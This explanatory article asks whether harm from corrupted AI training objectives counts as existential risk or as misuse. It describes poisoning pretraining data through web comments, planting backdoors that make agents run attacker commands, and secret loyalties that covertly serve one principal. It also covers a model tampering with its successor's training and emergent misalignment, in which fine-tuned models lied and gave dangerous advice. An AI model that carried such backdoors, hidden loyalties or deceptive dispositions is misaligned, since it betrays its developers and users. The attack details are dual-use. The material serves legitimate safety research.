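# Corrupted and adversarial training objectives: existential AI risk or human misuse?

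## The question and the categories it uses

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their behaviour from training rather than from responses written out by programmers. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the enormous set of numbers inside the system so that the system does better by some standard, called the training objective. The objective covers whatever the training rewards or has the system imitate. For a chatbot, it usually consists of a large body of text to imitate, feedback on the chatbot's answers from people or other software, and a formula that turns the feedback into a score.

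Each ingredient can go wrong. A stranger can slip doctored text into the data, a paid rater can mark bad answers as good, or a programmer can mistype the formula. Training then proceeds as usual and produces a system that is competent at the wrong thing. If the system is powerful enough, the harm could be very large and would resemble two dangers that AI researchers often discuss separately. These are existential risk, the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects, and misuse, the harm that people deliberately cause with AI. How to classify the harm from a corrupted objective depends partly on how training works and partly on what these two terms mean.

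### What it is to corrupt an objective

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Suppose the robot's maker means to award it a point for every mess it clears up, but a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus. The robot learns to avoid clearing up messes. Or suppose a rival firm slips thousands of photographs of littered floors, labelled "clean", into the training data. The robot learns to leave litter on the floor. In both cases, the training used an objective other than the one the maker meant to use. That is all "corrupted" means here, whether the cause is a mistake or sabotage.

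A corrupted objective goes wrong between the designer's choice and the training run. Other objectives are bad because the designer chose badly. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a designer who rewards the robot for seeing no mess, so the robot shuts its eyes. In that case, the training used exactly the data and formula the designer had picked. Much of the worry about AI going wrong concerns objectives like this one, which designers wrote in good faith but which failed to capture what they wanted.

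Corruption in this sense is common, and a small amount of data can cause it. When people compare two answers from a chatbot, some of them mark the worse one as better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls such flips ubiquitous. Harmful data can also corrupt a reward model, the component that learns from human ratings and then gives out scores during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains.

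The wrong sign has happened too. During OpenAI's work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a routine rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward, and the model trained towards the text that its human raters liked least. The paper's own mathematics makes it easy to see why one character matters so much. For a simplified version of the task, the ideal end state of training is

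π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model continues the prompt x with the text y, ρ(y|x) is the same probability before this round of training, r is the score, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Replacing r with −r makes the expression favour whatever scored worst. The factor ρ is unchanged, so the model still writes fluent English.

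### Accident, misuse and structure

Classifying AI dangers by intent goes back at least to Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Its table lists four ways a system might become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently, through changes the system makes to itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment. Yampolskiy thought that deliberate malevolent design was the most important of these problems and that safety researchers, who mostly studied poor design, were neglecting it. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used a later version of the table as its starting point for classifying the causes of AI risk across the whole literature.

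Amodei and colleagues gave the word "accident" its working definition a year after Yampolskiy's table. They wanted to discuss safety in terms of ordinary machine learning, without scenarios about superintelligence, and they took accidents as their subject. In fact they define the word three times. In the abstract an accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. The introduction adds carelessness about the learning process and errors of implementation. A later passage is broader: a designer had a certain task in mind, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The differences hardly matter for a robot that knocks over a vase. They matter a good deal for sabotage. A system trained on data that an enemy has doctored fits the broad wording perfectly well, since its designer had something else in mind, yet nobody would naturally put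 it down to poor design. The paper avoids the difficulty by listing attacks on machine-learning systems under "security" and the use of such systems to hurt people under "abuse", as related problems for other researchers. (Whether "accident" also implies that nobody is to blame is a matter of dispute.)

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) supplied the other half of the split in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They define malicious use loosely, as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and distinguish their work from AI safety research, which they say deals with unintended harm. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the two halves look more like a division of labour than rival theories.

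The division put corrupted training on the malicious side whenever there was an attacker. Brundage and colleagues include on that side anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody's security, as well as anyone who deploys one for that purpose. Their list of unsolved vulnerabilities includes data poisoning, which means deliberately placing examples in training data to change what a model learns, and the exploitation of flaws in the goals that designers give to autonomous systems. For the second, they cite *Concrete Problems*, which had treated such flaws as a source of accidents two years earlier, in 2016.

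*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. Misuse is the possibility that people "use AI in an unethical manner", with malice as the clearest case. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories consider only the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Their essay takes up threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which rival groups skimp on safety. The earlier malicious-use report, which Dafoe co-wrote, had expressly left out such threats.

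Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the programme. Replacing one careless engineer might have changed little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this perspective structural, and "structural risk" has since come to mean harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors. They offered it as a supplement to the older categories of accident and misuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*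 (2025) notes that people still often use those two categories to classify AI risks by intent.

Accidents and misuse are events, whereas misalignment is a condition of the system. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, and misaligned if its goals do not correspond to what its designers want them to be. But when an objective has been corrupted, designers and users may want different things, and the person who corrupted it may want something else again. It is therefore safer to define misalignment by the developer's intentions alone. In this sense, a misaligned system acts on aims or dispositions that its developer did not intend and would not endorse. Such a system can exist for years without hurting anyone, and an aligned system can do terrible damage if its developer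 wants it to.

### A size and a cause

"Existential" belongs to a different kind of classification. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal misfortune that one can get over. A genocide is local, and terminal for its victims. Existential risks are both global and terminal, because the outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not specify how the outcome comes about. Bostrom's list of sudden ways for intelligent life to end, ranked roughly by likelihood, puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and the accidental misuse of nanotechnology sixth.

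Recent writers distinguish a risk's cause from its severity. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify every risk by both. They call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential only if recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three existential outcomes: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. They treat misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competition as possible starting points, any of which might or might not lead to one of those outcomes.

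Asking whether a harm is existential risk or misuse is therefore a little like asking whether a fire was large or was arson, since it could have been both or neither.

| | Someone deliberately used AI to do harm | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential** | A small group uses obedient, superhuman AI to take permanent control of humanity | A superintelligent system, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device |
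| **Not existential** | A fraudster automates the writing of phishing emails | A self-driving test car hits and kills someone |

The superintelligent calculator is Bostrom's illustration of a programming mistake. The takeover by a small group is probably the table entry that readers will doubt most, because discussions of existential danger from AI are so often about AI that has escaped control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that control is what would make the takeover possible. They consider artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and suppose that it faithfully does what its operators want. Those operators would hold more power than any existing technology confers, and they could use it to subjugate everyone else. A system with aims of its own would be of little use to them, because they could not steer it. The argument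 assumes that such AI is a realistic prospect. It also does not show that the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, since a dictatorship is one only if it is irreversible. Still, the concept of misuse does not limit how severe the harm can be.

### In the person or in the system

Apart from how large the harm from a corrupted objective is, the question is whether the human or the system causes it.

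*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) explains that misuse, misalignment and accidents are usually distinguished by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, the people in power did not want it and it happened through error. Grace then describes a case that none of these definitions captures. Bob can rescue his struggling business by buying an AI system that devises business strategy. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually devote all the resources of the universe to keeping twenty-first-century companies nominally successful. The AI's strange values prevail because people like Bob knowingly accepted the bargain. On Grace's account, the outcome required both misuse by Bob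 and a misaligned AI.

Corrupted training can produce the same overlap between misuse and misalignment with fewer people involved. Suppose a saboteur deliberately gives a model an aim that its developer never intended, and the model acts on it. The sabotage looks like misuse, and the resulting model fits the definition of misalignment. Grey and Segerie allow for this case, writing that misuse can "enable misalignment by corrupting training processes" and that most real risks will mix their categories.

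The flipped sign shows how awkward it can be to choose a category. In Yampolskiy's paper, an attacker reverses the sign in the objective of a medical AI, which then tries to produce as many cases of cancer as it can. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign. If the attacker and the bug had made the same change to the same code, training would have produced practically the same model. Calling one case misuse and the other an accident therefore requires a difference in the people involved. If the label should depend on what the model is and does, both cases must get the same one.

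Six cases spread the possibilities out.

1. The outside poisoner plants doctored examples on public web pages, and a developer who knows nothing about them collects the pages as training data. The examples may install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
2. The criminal fine-tuner downloads an open model, one whose internal numbers anybody may copy, and trains it further until it helps with fraud and hacking.
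3. The disloyal employee works at an AI company and alters the training so that the model secretly advances the interests of one person or organisation. Such a hidden disposition is called a secret loyalty.
4. The sign error is OpenAI's bug in a far more capable system. One wrong character inverts the reward, and nobody notices in time.
5. The destructive developer sets out to build a system that will cause mass harm, trains it for that purpose and succeeds.
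6. The model that corrupts its successor is an AI system with a hand in training the next one. It changes the data or the feedback so that the new model acquires aims that no human chose.

The destructive developer is an odd member of the set because this developer trains the model on the intended objective. By the definition above, that objective is malicious but not corrupted. The case is still needed for comparison because the resulting model could be identical to one that a saboteur made without an honest developer's knowledge.

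## How a training objective gets corrupted

Developers build a large language model in stages, and different people can interfere with each one. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the public web. In post-training, the developer gives the model good answers to imitate, then has people or software score its own attempts. Once the model is released, customers or strangers may train it further for their own purposes. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) finds openings for an attacker at each of these stages but calls such attacks on language models in service "largely theoretical".

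### Points of entry

Pretraining data is the easiest target for an attacker to reach. An outsider can poison it without a password or a job at the company, by putting text on pages that the developer's software will later copy. The model is still scored on predicting the next token, but the attacker wrote some of those tokens, so training makes the model more likely to reproduce them in similar contexts.

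Text published on the web may not end up in a training set, because developers copy only part of the web and filter out much of what they copy. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that text planted in website comments has a 0.13% chance of being included. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

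Human feedback is harder to get at, and each piece of it counts for more. For the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI hired raters through a contractor. A rater saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. OpenAI then trained a reward model to make this fraction as large as possible, on average, over all the raters' choices:

e^(r(x,y_b)) / Σᵢ e^(r(x,yᵢ))

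Here x is the passage, y₀ to y₃ are the four continuations, b is the number of the continuation the rater picked, and r is the score the reward model gives. The fraction approaches 1 when the chosen continuation scores far above the others. A dishonest rater, or someone using a rater's account, supplies a false b. The reward model learns from it and reproduces the error in its scores. In the writing-style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to set the scores for two million attempts by the language model, or 400 attempts for each choice.

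Dishonest raters are harder to detect because honest raters also disagree. When judging sentiment, the OpenAI researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired raters 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the team collected ratings during training, the contractor sometimes identified a bad rater only after the team had used some of that person's answers.

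The reward code is the program that turns ratings and penalties into the number that training tries to raise. To corrupt it, somebody needs permission to edit the training software. The program applies the same formula to every example, so the whole training signal changes at once and no tainted document exists for anyone to find. Signs are especially easy to get wrong because some formulas in machine learning are rewards, which training should make large, and others are losses, which it should make small. The OpenAI paper itself prints the average logarithm of the fraction above under the name "loss". Anyone who took the label literally and made that quantity small would teach the reward model to rank the raters' favourites last. (This is evidently a slip of notation, since raters did prefer the trained models.)

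After release, anyone who can fine-tune the model controls both the examples and the formula. This requires only a download for an open model, and may require only a customer account for a closed one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier ChatGPT model, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The fine-tuner may also be a victim, such as a company that buys its examples from a contractor that an attacker has infiltrated.

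A criminal who fine-tunes a model does not clearly fit the definition of corruption. The original developer finished training the model as planned, and the criminal then trains it on exactly the objective the criminal wants. The objective is corrupted only if the original developer still counts as the one responsible for the model, which is doubtful once a stranger has a private copy.

A disloyal employee can use any of these routes by adding documents, changing ratings or editing the formula. The employee can also adjust the model's internal numbers directly, which Hershkovitz calls model poisoning to distinguish it from tampering with data, and may be able to change the tests that would reveal the tampering. The model that corrupts its successor is in much the same position if its developer lets it write training code or grade the new model's answers.

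### A model of bad data

Statisticians have a standard way to describe data from a partly untrustworthy source, which goes back to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, apply it to language models:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of clean documents, meaning a list of every possible document with the probability of drawing it. Q is the same kind of list for the foreign documents, and ε is the share of the training data that comes from Q. With ε = 0.001, one document in a thousand is foreign on average. Training on the mixture then means making the following quantity small:

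L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ)

Here θ is the set of the model's internal numbers, L_P is its average error on clean documents, and L_Q is its average error on foreign ones. The model makes an error on a foreign document when it fails to predict the document's contents, so reducing L_Q means learning the poisoned content.

How far does a little poison move the model? Let θ₀ be the numbers that work best on clean data. If the error changes smoothly around θ₀, then for small ε

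θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L_Q(θ₀)

The gradient ∇L_Q(θ₀) is the direction in which the error on foreign documents rises fastest, and the minus sign moves the model the opposite way. H describes how steeply the error on clean documents curves upwards around θ₀. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the movement largest in the directions where that error curves least.

The parameters move a distance proportional to ε, but the damage to the model's performance on clean text is proportional to ε², because θ₀ minimizes the loss on clean text and a small step away from it hardly changes that loss. On this account, cutting the poison by a factor of 100 cuts the general damage by a factor of 10,000, so a lightly poisoned model can look normal in ordinary tests.

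When Halder and colleagues trained real language models on poisoned text, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, which the smooth theory cannot produce. Their proposed explanation involves data in which rare examples carry much of the information. They measured general deterioration, which takes a larger share of poisoned text than a backdoor does.

### A model of bad reward

The contamination formula is not much help with a bug in the reward code, where every document may be genuine. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model that kind of failure. They consider an agent, a system that learns by acting and receiving rewards. It is always in one of a finite set of states S, and it picks an action from a set A. The transition function T(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Each state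 has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how good the state really is by the designers' standards. But the agent receives only

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C is the corruption function, which can distort the reward differently in each state. In a state where everything works, C_s returns the number it was given. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is, so a robot that maximises observed reward stays there.

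Ordinary reinforcement learning copes with noisy rewards, because random errors cancel out over many trials. Corruption is harder because the errors can all point the same way. To measure the cost, Everitt and colleagues use regret, which is the amount of true reward that an agent loses by comparison with the best possible agent, one that knows exactly what world it is in. They then prove an impossibility result. If the true reward and the corruption could be any functions at all,

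Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ · max_π̌ Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t)

M is the set of worlds the agent might be in, π is its strategy, s₀ is its starting state and t is the number of steps. Reg is the strategy's largest regret across the worlds in M, and the maximum on the right is over all strategies π̌. However the agent learns, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof compares any world with true reward Ṙ and corruption function C to a second world whose true reward is 1 − Ṙ. The second world's corruption function converts this back to Ṙ and then applies C, so the learner observes identical rewards in both worlds and has no basis for behaving differently. If it earns 90 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. If a perfectly informed agent could earn all 100 in either world, the learner falls short by 10 in one and by 90 in the other.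 Its worst-case shortfall is smallest when it earns 50 in each world, and that shortfall of 50 is half the maximum.

The result depends on allowing every kind of corruption. Everitt and colleagues show that richer evidence than reward alone, or some deliberate randomness in the agent's choices, can limit the losses if the designers can guarantee that some states are safe and that only a few others are corrupt. Without any such guarantee, the agent cannot infer the rewards its designers intended from the ones it observes.

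### What the formulas leave out

Neither model represents who or what caused the corruption. If a spammer, a foreign intelligence service and a faulty web crawler each added the same documents in the same places, ε and Q would be the same in all three cases, and so would the training. Everitt and colleagues use the corruption function to treat program bugs, deceived supervisors and hijacked reward channels as a single problem, and in one of their examples the agent does the hijacking itself. They also include rewards that a designer chose badly in good faith, such as the score in a boat-racing game that an agent could raise by going in circles.

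*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It expressly excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It therefore covers a saboteur's edit to the reward code but not the same edit made by a programmer by mistake.

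They have a reason for this, because intent does affect which Q or which C occurs. Suppose a clerk averages 1,000 measurements, all close to zero, and one of them is wrong. If the clerk misread a digit, the average will probably barely move. If somebody who wants to mislead the clerk can write in any number at all, a single entry of one million moves the average by a thousand. The share of bad data is 0.1% both times. An adversary with a budget of ε looks for

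Q* = the Q that maximises h(θ_ε(Q))

where θ_ε(Q) is the model that results from training on the mixture and h measures how well it serves the adversary's purpose. Chance supplies some Q or other, with no tendency to pick this one. Hershkovitz describes attacks that carry out the search literally, using optimisation to find the smallest change to the data that reliably has the desired effect.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of Q can matter. The researchers trained language models from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. They planted documents in the pretraining text to make the agent run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. The largest model had 4 billion parameters (internal numbers), and the planted documents made up 0.1% of its pretraining text. The trigger made the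 agent produce the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the documents were composed one way, but on only 3.2% when they were composed another way. Both experiments simulated a deliberate attack, so a random Q would presumably have been less effective than either.

An adversary also has a reason to hide the corruption. On standard tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one scored 58.3%. Accidental corruption is not designed to pass the developer's tests, although it may happen to. It can still be severe, because an arbitrary Q or C can be any distortion, including one that an adversary would have chosen.

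### How much poison it takes

Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents produced a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in each training set, and 100 documents never produced the backdoor. Until recently, researchers had usually described an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. That assumption was reassuring because developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes an impractical amount to write.

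The planted documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter. The shares for the smallest and largest models were therefore:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000

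The share fell by a factor of more than twenty, and the attack worked about as well.

The contamination formula suggests why extra clean text did not dilute the effect. Let p be the probability that a clean document contains the trigger and q the probability that a planted one does. Among all the documents that contain the trigger, the planted share is

εq / ((1 − ε)p + εq)

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, p is zero and the fraction equals 1, however small ε is. The model then learns about the trigger only from the attacker's text, and another hundred billion tokens of clean text would not contradict it. General deterioration is different because clean documents directly counteract it. The formula does not explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few, and it does not account for forgetting. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened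 a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

The 250 documents also planted only a very limited behaviour. The model produced gibberish after the trigger but did not pursue a goal or deceive anyone, so an attacker could use the backdoor only to disrupt the model's output. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that it does.

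| | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Smaller dose | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 100 documents: no backdoor | 250 documents: backdoor at every size |
| *SilentCall* | A hidden action by an agent | Fine-tuning | Under 750 examples: no backdoor | About 1,000 examples: backdoor common |
| Hu and colleagues | An agent runs an attacker's command | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 2,500 documents: works on 1.4% of prompts | About 500,000 documents: works on 20% of prompts |

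*SilentCall* (2026) confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. But this threshold was several times higher than 250, and clean data also helped the attacker. Without enough of it, the model misbehaved all the time instead of only when triggered, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

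The table's figures for Hu and colleagues come from single training runs with a rarer and less effective kind of trigger than the one that reached 92.7%. Even so, ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment had very little effect when the behaviour was an action and the model had gone through ordinary post-training. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 2,500 documents through website comments would take nearly two million attempts.

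The attack worked better on larger models. With the more effective trigger and the same 0.1% poisoning rate, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. They also planted only a fixed command. It is not yet known whether an outsider could use the same method to plant something as flexible as a goal, which they would need to do to achieve much more than sabotage.

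### One minus sign, twice

Changing a formula requires no documents. Two well-known cases involve almost the same change, one made by accident and the other on purpose.

The accident was OpenAI's bug, which occurred while the company was training its language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. The reward had two parts:

R = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

As before, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The second part penalises π for making a continuation more probable than ρ did, which discourages it from drifting away from natural language to get high scores.

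A minus sign in front of the entire reward would have produced

−r(x,y) + β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

which pays the model for drifting, and the usual result is incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty's two reversals cancelled, and the model trained on

R′ = −r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a training run in which only the judgement of good and bad was reversed. Raters were told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They describe the output as "maximally bad" and suggest that raters should have had a way to stop the training.

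The deliberate case began with an invitation to a conference. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, had a program that invented molecules and scored them. A Swiss government laboratory asked the company to speak about how such technology might be misused, a question the researchers had never considered. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published what they did next in 2022, and one of them, Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduces the account in a set of slides. Schematically, the program's usual score for a molecule m was

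S(m) = a(m) − λu(m)

where a is the molecule's predicted activity against a chosen target in the body, u is its predicted toxicity, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily toxicity counts against it. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity:

S′(m) = a(m) + λu(m)

In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

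Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and there is some reason to doubt predictions of this kind. A commenter who works on such models argued in a LessWrong discussion, *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, that they become unreliable when they predict compounds stronger than the known ones. Finding the few dangerous compounds among thousands of candidates would still be very difficult. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, says the hazard is how easily the program was redirected, with "little more than a change in sign in its objective". That point holds even if most of the 40,000 molecules were harmless.

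The two changes are mathematically the same. At OpenAI, r became −r, and in the drug program, −λu became +λu. Both left intact the part of the formula that kept the output competent. The drug researchers kept the reward for biological activity on purpose, since reversing the whole score would have favoured molecules that do nothing to their target. OpenAI's bug preserved fluency by luck. An attacker looking for the most harmful single edit to OpenAI's code might well have made the same change.

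Neither case involved malice. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the reversed reward, but the drug researchers wanted theirs as a demonstration. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a thought experiment in deliberately optimising for harm, which one of the college's academics co-wrote as a warning to the industry. Like the destructive developer's objective, the drug researchers' objective was not corrupted, because the program's own developers chose it. If an employee had secretly made the same edit in the hope of selling the results, the objective would have been corrupted and the act would have been misuse.

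## What corrupted training leaves in the model

Corrupted training may leave a fixed response to a trigger, a broad change in the model's character, or a goal that the model pursues in situations nobody trained it for. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted taught a model to print gibberish after a trigger but didn't otherwise change its behaviour. OpenAI's minus sign error had a broader effect, making a model's output obscene in general. Researchers have planted fixed responses many times and have changed models' characters fairly often, but there is much less evidence for planted goals.

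### A response, a character or a goal

Suppose an AI assistant handles purchasing for a large company, and somebody has tampered with its training in favour of a supplier called Northgate.

The tampering may have left a fixed response in which the assistant recommends Northgate whenever an order contains a certain code. The tamperer chose both the code and the recommendation, so if the code appears in a request to translate a letter, the assistant either recommends Northgate pointlessly or does nothing unusual.

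Or the assistant may have become dishonest in general. It recommends Northgate, but it also invents delivery dates and gives dangerous medical advice to an employee with a headache, and most of this doesn't help Northgate.

With a planted goal, the assistant recommends Northgate for purchases. When a manager asks it to draft the rules for a tender, it writes rules that only Northgate can meet, even though nobody taught it anything about tenders. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes this from an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker specifies the behaviour. With a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies whose interests to advance, and the model works out how. To do so, it needs some representation of who Northgate is, what would help it, and when acting would be too risky.

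*A research agenda for secret loyalties* measures such dispositions on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates them, and how wide a range of actions they can lead to. A typical backdoor is narrow on both. A goal that the model pursues only after it sees a password is narrow on the first scale but can be broad on the second, so a disposition with a trigger is not necessarily a reflex. A disposition can also be broad without being a goal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that secret loyalties favour particular principals (the people or organisations a model serves), whereas a general worsening of the model's behaviour does not.

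A single recommendation of Northgate cannot show which of these has happened, so a tester has to change the circumstances. If the bad behaviour appears only with the code and is always the same, it is probably a fixed response. Bad answers to unrelated questions suggest a changed character. To look for a goal, the tester could block the assistant's usual way of helping Northgate and see whether it finds another. The tester could also set up a purchase that would ruin Northgate, perhaps by exposing an illegal contract. A model with a fixed response would still recommend the firm, but a model pursuing Northgate's interests would not. These two tests can miss a goal if the model is too weak to find a second route or foresee the ruin.

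Read literally, the definition of misalignment covers all of these, since even a backdoor is a disposition that the developer did not intend. But a fixed response is more like a hidden flaw in ordinary software. Somebody wrote down what it does, and the developer can stop it by blocking the trigger. Misalignment worries researchers largely because nobody has such a list, and what the model does in a new situation depends on what it has become. That is true of a changed character and of a goal. (Whether having a goal makes the model an agent is a further question.)

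### Insecure code

In the best-known case of training changing a model's character, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied insecure code, unasked and without warning. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and published a journal version of the paper in 2026. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for coding.

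Most of the answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Other training data can produce higher rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the rate from zero to 40.7%.

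Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither set produced broad misalignment in their tests. They suggested that the second was harmless because the assistant now had a reason other than malice to write insecure code.

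Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how this explanation would work. Let M be the hypothesis that the assistant in the examples is a character who harms users, H the hypothesis that it is an honest one, and D the examples:

P(M|D) / P(H|D) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(D|M) / P(D|H)]

Suppose the odds that the assistant is harmful rather than honest start at 1 to 10,000, and that a harmful assistant would write insecure code half the time, while an honest one would do so by mistake a twentieth of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by ten, so four examples make them even and eight make them 10,000 to 1 in favour of the harmful character. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters supply it, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 10,000 after 6,000 examples. The numbers are illustrative, and training does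 not literally do this calculation, but a model that has learned to predict text by guessing at its author might change in roughly this way.

Nadaf compared this explanation with another, in which learning to write bad code happens to disturb the parts of the model that control its other behaviour. Before any harmful training, a 14-billion-parameter model read the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in its internal activity identified a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Suppressing those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model apparently contained the reckless character, or something like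 it, before it was trained on the bad data. This is good evidence for the guessing explanation, though it comes from one model, and the suppression also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

The evidence on stated purpose is weaker. At the first training step, insecure code pushed Nadaf's model towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the same code with a request for it. The difference was about 7% of the push common to both. After 375 steps, the direction was reversed: models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on requested insecure code.

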